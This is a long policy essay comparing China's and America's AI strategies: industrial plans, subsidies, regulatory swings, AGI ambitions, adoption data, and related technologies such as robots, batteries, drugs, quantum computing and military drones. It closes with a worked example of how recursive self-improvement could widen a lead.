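China's 15th five-year plan, approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists. The government wants core digital industries to produce 12.5% of GDP, up from about 10.5% in 2025, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence more than 50 times*. The government also intends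 to study the construction of very large computing clusters, buy computing services for public use and make computing cheaper for small companies.

Some of this is a response to the United States. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the same collection that Chinese officials wrote the previous plan before Washington imposed broad chip controls. They now put much more weight on technology that foreigners can't cut off. China has kept its general aim since 2017, but American policy has changed how it pursues it.

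### How a target becomes money

Provinces and cities do much of the spending. Senior party officials promote mayors and governors partly for meeting national goals, so a new priority in Beijing soon leads to dozens of local plans. Local governments can offer land, tax breaks, cheap electricity and subsidised computing. Ministries also plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for AI in manufacturing, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The plan gives each province a reason to get its own factories on the list.

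Investment comes partly through guidance funds, in which a government puts in some of the money and the fund's managers raise the rest from state companies, banks and private investors. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that robots and other "embodied AI" are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. A separate national AI fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Triolo reports that bank loans to small and medium technology companies reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $510 billion) by the end of 2025, and that some large banks want to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

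Government purchasing also gives Chinese suppliers an advantage. The finance ministry has proposed that officials reduce the price of domestic products by 20% when they compare bids:

price used in the comparison = 0.8 × domestic bid

If a foreign supplier offers a system for 100 million yuan, a Chinese supplier can bid almost 125 million and still win, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. The government pays the full price, so the rule works as a subsidy for Chinese suppliers.

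Companies often adapt before anyone orders them to. Charles Sun of Yale explains in DigiChina that Z.ai prepared its models for Huawei's chips before the new five-year plan was final, because large public contracts require this in practice. Alibaba has built clusters of its own chips that serve more than 400 customers. Sun sees DeepSeek's open weights as a commercial choice that happens to suit the government. When a company does what Beijing wants, that is therefore weak evidence that Beijing controls it.

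### Electric cars and Made in China 2025

Electric cars are the best evidence that steady support can work. China's government began subsidising them in 2009, when few people wanted one. In 2012 it set a target of 5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020, and about 4.9 million were on the road by then. It next aimed for these vehicles to make up about 20% of new car sales in 2025, and their actual share was nearly half. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated government support from 2009 to 2023 at about $231 billion.

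American support for electric cars was less reliable than China's. Congress created a tax credit of up to $7,500 per car, limited it for manufacturers that sold many cars, expanded it in 2022 and ended it in September 2025. A company planning a battery factory to last 20 years could count on much less support in the United States.

Continuity was only one reason for China's success. Dozens of Chinese carmakers competed for buyers, big cities gave electric cars easier access to number plates, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai strengthened local suppliers. There was also waste. In 2016 the finance ministry caught companies claiming subsidies for vehicles they had never made, and too many factories later led to a price war that hurt most manufacturers.

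Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries that Beijing published in 2015, had mixed results. China did very well in batteries, high-speed trains and ships. It also aimed to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025, but most outside estimates put the actual share below a third. Its passenger jet, the C919, still flies with Western engines. After American complaints in 2018, officials stopped using the plan's name but kept its aims. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that state support now reaches every stage of production, from materials and machine tools to services, and that other countries increasingly depend on Chinese suppliers.

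All ten industries had the same government and the same plan, so continuity can't explain why some did so much better than others. Battery makers could improve a little each year without relying on a machine that a foreign supplier could withhold, but chipmakers needed ASML's EUV machines and couldn't buy them. AI depends on both kinds of progress. Chinese developers can improve their software quickly using published research, but two decades of state support have not yet given them enough good chips.

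### Abrupt changes under one party

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government turned against some of its most successful technology companies, although its leader and its AI plan stayed the same. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April. In July 2021 they investigated the taxi app Didi days after it listed in New York, and the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

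Regulators had some good reasons for the campaign. Alibaba had forced merchants not to sell on competing sites, and Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while carrying little of the risk. But investors learned from the campaign's speed that a profitable business could suddenly become illegal. Angela Zhang, a law professor who generally thinks Chinese regulation helps new technology, accepts in DigiChina that such sharp swings in policy can frighten investors and founders.

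It is hard to say how much the crackdown slowed Chinese AI, because investment in start-ups fell in the same years as Covid lockdowns, a property crisis and American restrictions. The crackdown was at least badly timed, since Chinese internet companies had spent two years cutting costs and trying to satisfy regulators when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, which most observers took as a sign that the government wanted private companies to invest again.

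Suspected corruption and business failures have hurt China's state-backed chip investments. Beijing has set up three rounds of its national chip fund since 2014, totaling about 690 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. In 2022 investigators detained the fund's head and several managers on suspicion of corruption. The fund had invested in companies belonging to Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that failed to repay its debts in 2020, and a court later gave the group's former chairman a suspended death sentence. In Wuhan, local officials backed a planned 128-billion-yuan chip factory whose founders had no real experience in the industry. The project closed without producing a commercial chip.

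The same fund invested in SMIC and in Chinese memory makers, including CXMT, on which Huawei now depends. No private investor would have paid for so many years of losses. The programme wasted a lot of money, but it gave China a chip industry it would not otherwise have had.

Copying between provinces also helps explain why many Chinese data centres are partly empty. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant, writes in DigiChina that local governments raced to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The new five-year plan gives Beijing more control over where data centres go, and Schaefer expects a national network to send computing work to centres with spare capacity.

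Duplication probably does more harm in AI than it did in cars, because good chips are scarce. A failed car company doesn't deprive BYD of steel, but a few hundred accelerators in each of many local data centres are of little use to a developer that needs ten thousand in one place. Schaefer also notes that Chinese organisations use shared cloud computing at a rate of 28%, against about 60% in the United States, which spreads the chips even more thinly.

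### Xi Jinping's succession

Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012. China removed its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 with no obvious successor. The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74.

If Xi stays, the AI plans will probably continue, but they will depend heavily on one person's judgement. Officials who disagree with a leader this powerful have little reason to say so, and bad policies can last as a result. For example, China kept its strict Covid lockdowns for almost three years, at a growing economic cost, then abandoned them within a few weeks in December 2022.

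The AI Plus targets run to 2035, when Xi will be 82, so China may well change leaders before then. The party's last orderly handover was in 2012. If Xi became ill or faced a serious challenge, local officials might delay large projects until they knew whose priorities to follow. A new leader would be unlikely to drop AI, which has wide support in the party, but might treat private companies very differently. The United States will hold two more presidential elections by the end of 2032.

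### American orders made and revoked

American presidents set much of their AI policy by executive order, which the next president can revoke with another order. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Some other policies changed less than the announcements suggested.

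| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports on powerful models | Compulsory | Revoked; voluntary early access for the government from June 2026 |
| Federal land for data centres | Order in January 2025 | Revoked in July 2025 and replaced by an order with a similar aim |
| Government testing of models | AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 | Renamed CAISI, which still tests models |
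| Support for chip factories | $39 billion in grants under a 2022 law | Law kept; grants to Intel became part of a government stake of about 10% |
| Visas for AI specialists | Easier | $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, announced in September 2025 |

Changes to research funding and immigration policy may do more lasting harm. Congress refused most of the White House's proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, but the agency still cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants in 2025. A laboratory that loses its grant may also lose its students, and restoring the budget a year later doesn't bring them back. Chan argues that university researchers already lack enough computing power for work that has no quick commercial use.

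The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. OpenAI can afford the $100,000 fee to hire a good researcher, but a small start-up or a university often can't. The government's treatment of Chinese students also changed quickly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" some of their visas, and in August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. This uncertainty may lead students to spend the five years of a doctorate elsewhere, even if they would have received a visa.

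In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

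On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the system for early access to models.

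The president who had cancelled compulsory safety reports was seeking early access to new models 17 months later. The chip-control reversals of 2025 also happened within one presidency, much as China's crackdown happened under one leader. Elections are only one cause of unstable policy, and a government with few limits on its leader can be unpredictable for years between elections.

### What stayed the same in America

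Democrats and Republicans both want the United States to stay ahead of China, build more data centres and make more chips at home. Biden and Trump both restricted chip sales to China, though Trump loosened some limits, and both supported chip factories in Arizona. Chorzempa finds that the two countries' plans are more alike than one would expect from their politics. Both governments describe AI as part of a strategic contest, want it to spread quickly and support open models. They differ most over the role of the state, since the US government mainly tries to remove obstacles while the Chinese government pays for chips, computing networks and data.

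Private investment depends much less on who is president. OpenAI's computing capacity grew as fast in 2025, almost entirely under Trump, as it had in 2024 under Biden. In April 2026 Chan estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. That is nearly five times China's $138 billion venture fund, which will invest over many years and also in technologies other than AI. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years.

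Washington can still disrupt AI companies, as Anthropic found in June, but a company that loses the use of a model for 19 days can keep training the next one. Unstable policy does more damage to inputs that take many years to build and that companies can't easily provide for themselves, such as power lines, basic research and a steady flow of foreign students. Chinese chipmaking has also needed long-term state funding. China's policy continuity therefore helps it most with the inputs where it is trying to catch up or already leads. Policy instability in the United States has so far had little effect on the spending that keeps American models ahead.

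### Is Beijing trying to build general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this proposal and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as signs of an American race. It argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, fear of China is a weaker reason for the United States to hurry.

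Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and The Wire China found no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style project. The Chinese government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan has only a phrase about exploring "pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, concludes in DigiChina that Beijing treats AGI as a reasonable long-term subject for research but doesn't want companies to neglect everything else to pursue it.

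The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues the opposite. The 2017 plan already included research on general AI, and in 2018 Xi told the party's top leaders that scientists should enter unexplored areas of AI. Beijing's city government helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures to support the field in 2023. Anhui and Shanghai followed with their own programmes. According to the paper, Chinese leaders consider frontier research and industrial use parts of one strategy, so evidence of industrial use doesn't rule out frontier research.

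The last point is a good one, but some of the evidence for it is thin. Jamestown's analysis treats the AI Plus targets for intelligent terminals and agents as close to an AGI policy, although better phones would help meet those targets. Local competitions and institutes show that officials are interested in the subject, but they cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the same Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian (2026) thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is. The new five-year plan has a separate term for general-purpose models, so its phrase about general AI probably refers to something more ambitious. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that everything depends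 on it.

Several Chinese companies are more convinced about AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has long said that AGI is the goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the final aim. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats these two as exceptions, but Qian also quotes Z.ai, MiniMax and many leading scientists. Z.ai's chief executive was speaking shortly before the company sold shares, when it had an incentive to sound ambitious.

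Many American developers expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) through recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes better AI software, which then produces an even better model. This needs enormous amounts of computing power. Many Chinese scientists think general intelligence also requires a body. A model would predict how the physical world will respond to an action, a robot would try the action, and the result would become new training data. Zheng Nanning, who has described AGI in roughly these terms, briefed Xi and other top leaders in April 2025. Qian notes that this theory suits a country with many factories and too few chips, just as the American theory suits companies with plenty of chips.

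The companies' practices may be more informative than the names they give them. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, though it would look like an early form of that to an American laboratory. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, summarised in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), found that companies building general-purpose foundation models make up about a fifth of the developers in both countries.

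Most likely, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government supports them without having made AGI a national goal. The American government hasn't built an AGI project on the scale its commission proposed either, so the two governments differ less on AGI than their companies do. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the main goal of Chinese AI, whereas it is the main goal in Silicon Valley.

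This could change quickly. The state reportedly plans to invest $295 billion in AI computing by 2030, about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $30 billion in today's money. Officials seem to want the computing for general use, but they could assign much of it to one large training effort if China had enough good chips. Limits on the release of Chinese models would be another sign of change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Chinese developers felt no government pressure to stop publishing their weights, although press reports said that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models.

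### Which country uses AI more?

If Beijing mainly wants people to use AI, adoption is a fairer test of its policy than a ranking of models. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million Chinese people used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. The second row of the table comes from Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

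| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI, late 2025 | 42.8% of the whole population | 54.6% of working-age adults |
| People using AI daily at work, autumn 2026 | 47.8% of surveyed professionals | 16% of employees |

China Innovation Watch concludes from the first row that China is behind, but its Chinese figure includes children and old people, who use AI less. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64. If four-fifths of the 602 million users were in that age group, about 53% of working-age Chinese people used generative AI, almost the same share as in the United States.

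The second row exaggerates China's lead because the Chinese survey, which an online recruitment company helped run, covered professionals, while Gallup surveyed employees of all kinds, including cooks and drivers. Surveys of companies are hard to compare for the same reason. Xinhua cites a KPMG report that 81% of Chinese companies surveyed had AI agents in their technology departments, against 69% worldwide. Fortune reported Census Bureau figures in December 2026 showing that only a quarter of American businesses used AI at all. But the Census Bureau includes very small firms, while KPMG mostly surveys large ones.

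Adoption has clearly grown fast in China, where the share of professionals using AI every day rose by 16 percentage points in a year. These figures don't show that China is ahead or that AI Plus caused the growth, since cheap and capable models would have attracted users anyway. They also don't measure how useful the AI is. In a survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said that returns from AI were below expectations, and many couldn't calculate the return at all, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). Local officials could therefore meet the 70% target for 2027 even if many companies gain little from the AI they installed.

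## Robots, biotechnology and quantum computing: is AI the technology that decides?

A lead in AI would decide the wider contest between the United States and China only if AI matters more than the other things the two countries make and invent. China is strong in many other technologies and far ahead in a few. Whether these strengths make up for its shortage of AI chips depends on how technology turns into national power. One theory is that power goes to the country that uses a broadly useful technology most widely. Others argue that power depends on several technologies together, or that AI outweighs the rest because it speeds up all research.

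### Why two rankings disagree

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) compares countries' research in 74 technologies. Its March 2026 update ranks China first in 69 of them for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous edition, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

ASPI (2024) measures each country's share of the most-cited 10% of research papers in each field, comparing only papers from the same year. It divides credit for a paper equally among its authors, then divides each author's share equally among their institutions. ASPI rates the risk of monopoly as "high" when a country publishes at least three times as much of this highly cited research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. China met both conditions in 41 technologies, up from 33 a year earlier. Machine learning and advanced robotics were among the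 additions.

ASPI says it measures research effort, which points to a country's future technological level rather than its present one. China produced about 75% of the most-cited research on advanced aircraft engines in 2025, up from almost none in 2005, according to ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, yet China's C919 passenger jet still flies with Western engines. Besides research, an engine maker needs specialised suppliers and decades of experience with engines in service.

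Counting papers also misses research that companies keep secret. Because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their most valuable work, China overtook the United States in natural language processing in the 2026 edition, even though the best language models were still American. Citation counts are also skewed because researchers tend to cite people from their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, found that this habit was stronger in China than in any other major country. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in science as a whole.

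Harvard's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States ahead of China in all five of the fields it compares, almost the opposite of ASPI's result. It combines more than 3,000 figures on money, skilled people, production and other factors. Semiconductors count for 35% of the total score, AI for 25%, biotechnology for 20%, space for 15% and quantum technology for 5%. These weights reflect judgements about matters such as military use, supply-chain risk and how soon a technology will mature.

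The United States leads in every field of the Harvard index, so different weights would change only the size of its lead. The choice of fields matters more. Rosenbach and colleagues left out robots and batteries, two of China's strongest industries, whereas the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026) includes robotics and energy among its ten main technologies. If the index had a field in which China led, the weights could determine which country came first.

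### Robots and batteries

Sales and production figures are a better guide to industrial strength than either ranking. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese companies made 55% of the robots installed in China. Their sales in China rose by 15%, but foreign suppliers' sales rose by 27%, so Chinese companies aren't steadily displacing foreign ones. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics factories bought the most robots, followed by carmakers.

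China has so many factory workers that its robots are still fairly thinly spread. The Robot Report puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, behind the United States, Germany (449) and South Korea (1,220). The International Federation of Robotics had earlier published a figure of 470 for China. The two figures differ mostly because they rest on different numbers of workers. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports about two million industrial robots in China, so a density of 166 implies 120 million factory workers, which is plausible, while 470 would imply only about 43 million.

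Luong argues that these factories give China a way to improve its AI that American chip controls barely affect. Cheap open models run machines and robots, the machines produce data about the physical world, and developers use the data to train better models. The government encourages this by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that this process produces better models. Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, and a million recordings of the same weld are of little use for training. Robots that handle unfamiliar objects would produce more useful data, but there are still few of them.

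China's lead in batteries is larger and more secure. An official of the International Renewable Energy Agency said that 56% of the battery storage installed worldwide in 2025 came from China (Xinhua, 2026, *China leads global battery storage and cost reduction, says IRENA official*). China also makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Wan Gang, a former science minister, said that gaps remained in some core technologies and in recycling (Zhang, 2026, *China builds world’s largest battery industry; R&D should accelerate*). Even so, McBride (2026, *Battery Geopolitics*) has good reason to treat batteries as a strategic technology in their own right, because electric cars, drones, mobile robots and data centres all use them.

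### New medicines

Western drug companies increasingly buy the rights to medicines that Chinese companies discovered. The Chinese company usually keeps the rights in China, and the buyer pays to develop and sell the drug elsewhere. These deals were worth a record of more than $100 billion in the first half of 2026 (闫, 2026, *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1*). By September the total had passed $120 billion, up 36% on a year earlier (People's Daily Online, 2026, *中国イノベーティブ医薬品の海外進出加速 海外ライセンス契約総額1200億ドル超*). Licences that Chinese companies bought from abroad were expected to total only a little over $2 billion in the whole year (Yicai Global, *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion*).

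The headline totals greatly exaggerate what Chinese companies receive. In a recent deal for a cancer drug, the German company Bayer agreed to pay Hansoh Pharma $150 million upfront and up to $3.1 billion more if the drug reaches certain milestones, according to Global Times' *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). The upfront payment is under 5% of the total. If that share were typical, about $5.5 billion of the $120 billion would be paid upfront. Most experimental drugs fail, so much of the rest will never be paid.

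AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to deals with Chinese drugmakers since the start of 2025, according to Fidler (2025), in *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*. *Can AI collaborations power China's next wave of blockbuster drug deals?* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese official who put the country's share of new therapies in development worldwide at 30%. China is weaker at the later stages. Specialists cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs' Int'l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* said its companies still struggle to run international trials and sell drugs abroad.

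Rosenbach and colleagues thought biotechnology was the field in which China could overtake the United States soonest. That would matter for health and profits, but it would give Beijing less leverage than its rare earths do, because a Western company that has bought the rights to a drug can usually make it elsewhere. The political reaction may come first. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) describes growing concern in Washington about what such licensing deals mean for national security.

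### Quantum technology

Quantum computers use qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and should solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary computers. One of these is breaking the encryption that protects most internet traffic, but today's machines are much too small and make too many errors to do it.

The United States led quantum computing research in ASPI's data for 2020 to 2024, Asia Times reports. It probably still does, because quantum computing was not among the three fields in which China took the lead in the next edition. In December 2024 Google published results from a 105-qubit chip that made fewer errors when it used more qubits to store each piece of information. Large quantum computers will need this property. A Chinese team reported a similar result about a year later. China is stronger in quantum sensing and in quantum communication, which uses single particles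 of light to reveal eavesdropping. China launched the first quantum communication satellite in 2016.

A country that secretly built a large quantum computer could read much of its rival's stored messages. But governments and companies have begun to adopt new encryption designed to resist such machines, so the longer one takes to build, the less useful it will be. The 5% weight that the Harvard index gives quantum computing seems about right for now.

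### Drones: cheap production or AI?

Drones are a good test of how much AI adds to military power, because Ukraine and Russia have used so many of them. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. The most common type costs about $500 and carries a small bomb and a camera, which a remote pilot uses to steer it into its target. Most miss, often because jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres.

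AI can help with those last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a target, and a small vision model on the drone keeps it on course after the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10% to 20% of flights to around 70% to 80%. The cost of each hit is easy to work out:

cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit

The table assumes that the AI equipment adds $100 and raises the success rate from 20% to 70%. The $5,000 drone's price is about what the Pentagon planned to pay per drone in the first phase of a programme to buy large numbers of small attack drones.

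| Drone | Cost per hit without AI | Cost per hit with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,500 | $860 |
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $7,300 |

In this example, AI cuts the cost per hit to about a third, while a cheap supply chain cuts it to about a tenth. An army with cheap drones and no AI therefore gets almost three times as many hits for its money as one with expensive drones and AI. AI is worth more when pilots are scarce, since with it each hit takes about one and a half flights instead of five. Both sides in Ukraine also use an alternative to AI, drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect.

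China benefits most from cheap drone production. The Shenzhen company DJI is thought to sell more than 70% of the world's commercial drones, and Chinese suppliers make most of the motors, batteries and cameras that other countries' drone makers use. In October 2024 Beijing put sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. The Pentagon hopes larger orders will lower the price it pays per drone to $2,300, but even at that price and with AI, each hit would cost about $3,400.

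The AI in these drones also has little to do with the race between Claude and Kimi. A vision model that follows a lorry runs on a cheap chip, and either country can make one. The drones used in Ukraine would be hard to use in a war over Taiwan, because most fly 10 to 20 kilometres and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Drones that can cross it cost far more, so their price advantage might be smaller and good guidance might be more valuable.

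### What the Chinese military does with AI

Since 2019, China's armed forces have officially aimed for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to sense, decide and act. Purchasing records are the best public evidence of how they have pursued it. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon. Most of the contracts were for fairly ordinary purposes, such as analysing images, predicting equipment failures and steering unmanned vehicles.

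Military interest in language models came later. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. In January 2026 Chinese state television said that one soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones.

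Tenders and demonstrations show what the military wants and what its suppliers advertise, but not whether a system worked or whether a swarm can withstand an enemy's jamming. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its engineers have little combat data of their own, whereas American commanders have used AI to find targets in real wars, including for strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. However, open weights give the Chinese military several good models that it can run on its own computers, without sending secrets to a company or depending on foreign permission, and a model that is six months behind is probably good enough for that purpose.

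### Does power go to the country that uses a technology most widely?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents things. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic power shifts towards the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across most of the economy. Spreading it takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. The usual rival theory is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits.

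Ding compares the theories in three periods:

- In the first industrial revolution, Britain had fewer outstanding scientists than France but many more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, and it put machines to work in more trades.
- Before the First World War, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemistry. American productivity grew faster because factories of all kinds adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.
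- In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, and Ding attributes this largely to America's larger supply of software engineers, who spread computers through the rest of the economy.

The Japanese case is the most useful for judging China. In the 1980s, observers drew the wrong conclusion from a list of industries in which Japan was winning, and the list of Chinese successes now is much like it. But Ding's three cases are too few to rule out other causes. The United States had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials before 1914, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the 1990s and then an ageing population. Ding's argument is also about economic growth, and a country can be dangerous without being the most productive, as Germany was in 1939 and the Soviet Union was for decades.

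Weather forecasting, a much smaller field, provides some further evidence. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how several countries adopted computer forecasts after an American team showed in 1950 that they could work. The United States produced them regularly from 1955. Britain had the experts and some access to computers, but the scientist in charge of its programme thought machines would take the joy out of forecasting, and regular forecasts began there only in 1965, within about a month of a new director's arrival. This supports Ding's view that institutions matter a great deal. Japan's experience supports it less well, because its researchers did excellent work in the 1950s but had no suitable computer until 1959.

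American export controls in 1948 led the Swedish government to build its own computers, one of which was briefly the fastest in the world. When Washington relaxed the controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM destroyed the Swedish industry. Nvidia's supporters want its sales to China to have a similar effect on Huawei. Beijing has learned to prevent this, as its orders not to buy Nvidia's chips show, and it has a much larger home market to protect.

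If Ding is right, China's lag matters little as long as it stays short, and the country that trains more people to use AI well will gain more from it. That doesn't clearly favour China, because roughly equal shares of working-age people use AI in the two countries and Chinese organisations use cloud computing much less than American ones. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it. China's use of robots is evidence against this, though it has fewer robots per factory worker than Germany.

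AI may need less help to spread than electricity did, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the past is a guide. Factories that switched from steam to electric motors had to rebuild their floors and retrain their staff, whereas a company that adopts an AI agent can ask the agent to write the software that connects it to the company's other systems. If that works well, the skills Ding emphasises will become less scarce, and access to the best models and the chips to run them will matter more.

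### Several technologies at once

Rosenbach and colleagues think a great power needs an edge across many technologies, because progress in one helps the others. For example, AI helps biologists find drugs, and quantum research can lead to better materials for chips. Beijing seems to plan the same way. *China steps up frontier science push with new program* (Ma, 2026) reports that China's science ministry listed AI among its research priorities for 2026 to 2030, together with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, chips and the deep sea.

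The events of 2025 support this view fairly well. The United States led in AI, but China's hold on rare earths still forced it to suspend a technology rule. China could apply more such pressure. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that Chinese scientists have identified 63 sectors in which China might benefit from restricting exports. The list is a proposal by researchers, and Beijing may never act on most of it.

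One technology can also offset another through physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a country's AI as growing quickly at first, then slowing as it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled staff. A rival can make the slowdown come sooner by damaging any of these. The paper mentions Iran's use of drones against data centres. A drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can damage a building that holds billions of dollars' worth of chips, so even the country with the best AI needs good air defence. However, the model has no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI capacity such attacks would destroy.

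The view that everything matters is very hard to prove wrong, because it can explain any outcome afterwards. It becomes more useful when it identifies what each country can't replace quickly. By that standard, quantum computing hardly matters yet, while batteries, magnets and advanced chips matter a lot. The United States can't soon replace the batteries and magnets, and China can't soon replace the chips. We would therefore expect the two countries to bargain, with neither able to force the other to give up, and this is roughly what happened in 2025.

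### How an AI lead could grow

The case for treating AI as special rests on recursive self-improvement. Unlike a better battery, a better AI model can help to build its successor. If that effect is strong, a small lead could become a large one within a year or two, and the leader could then use its AI to catch up in everything else.

Suppose a rival is eight months behind. Measure progress in months at the old pace, meaning the amount the leader used to achieve in one month. AI then makes the leader's research three times as fast, while the rival continues as before. Over the next eight months, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the rival makes eight:

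new gap = 8 + 24 − 8 = 24 months' worth

The usual measure of lag would not show this at first. After those eight months, the rival's best model is as good as the leader's was at the start, so the rival is still eight months behind by the calendar. If neither side's pace changed for another eight months, the gap would reach 40 months' worth of progress and the lag about 13 months. Detecting a runaway lead early therefore requires tracking how fast the leader's scores are rising as well as how long the rival takes to match them.

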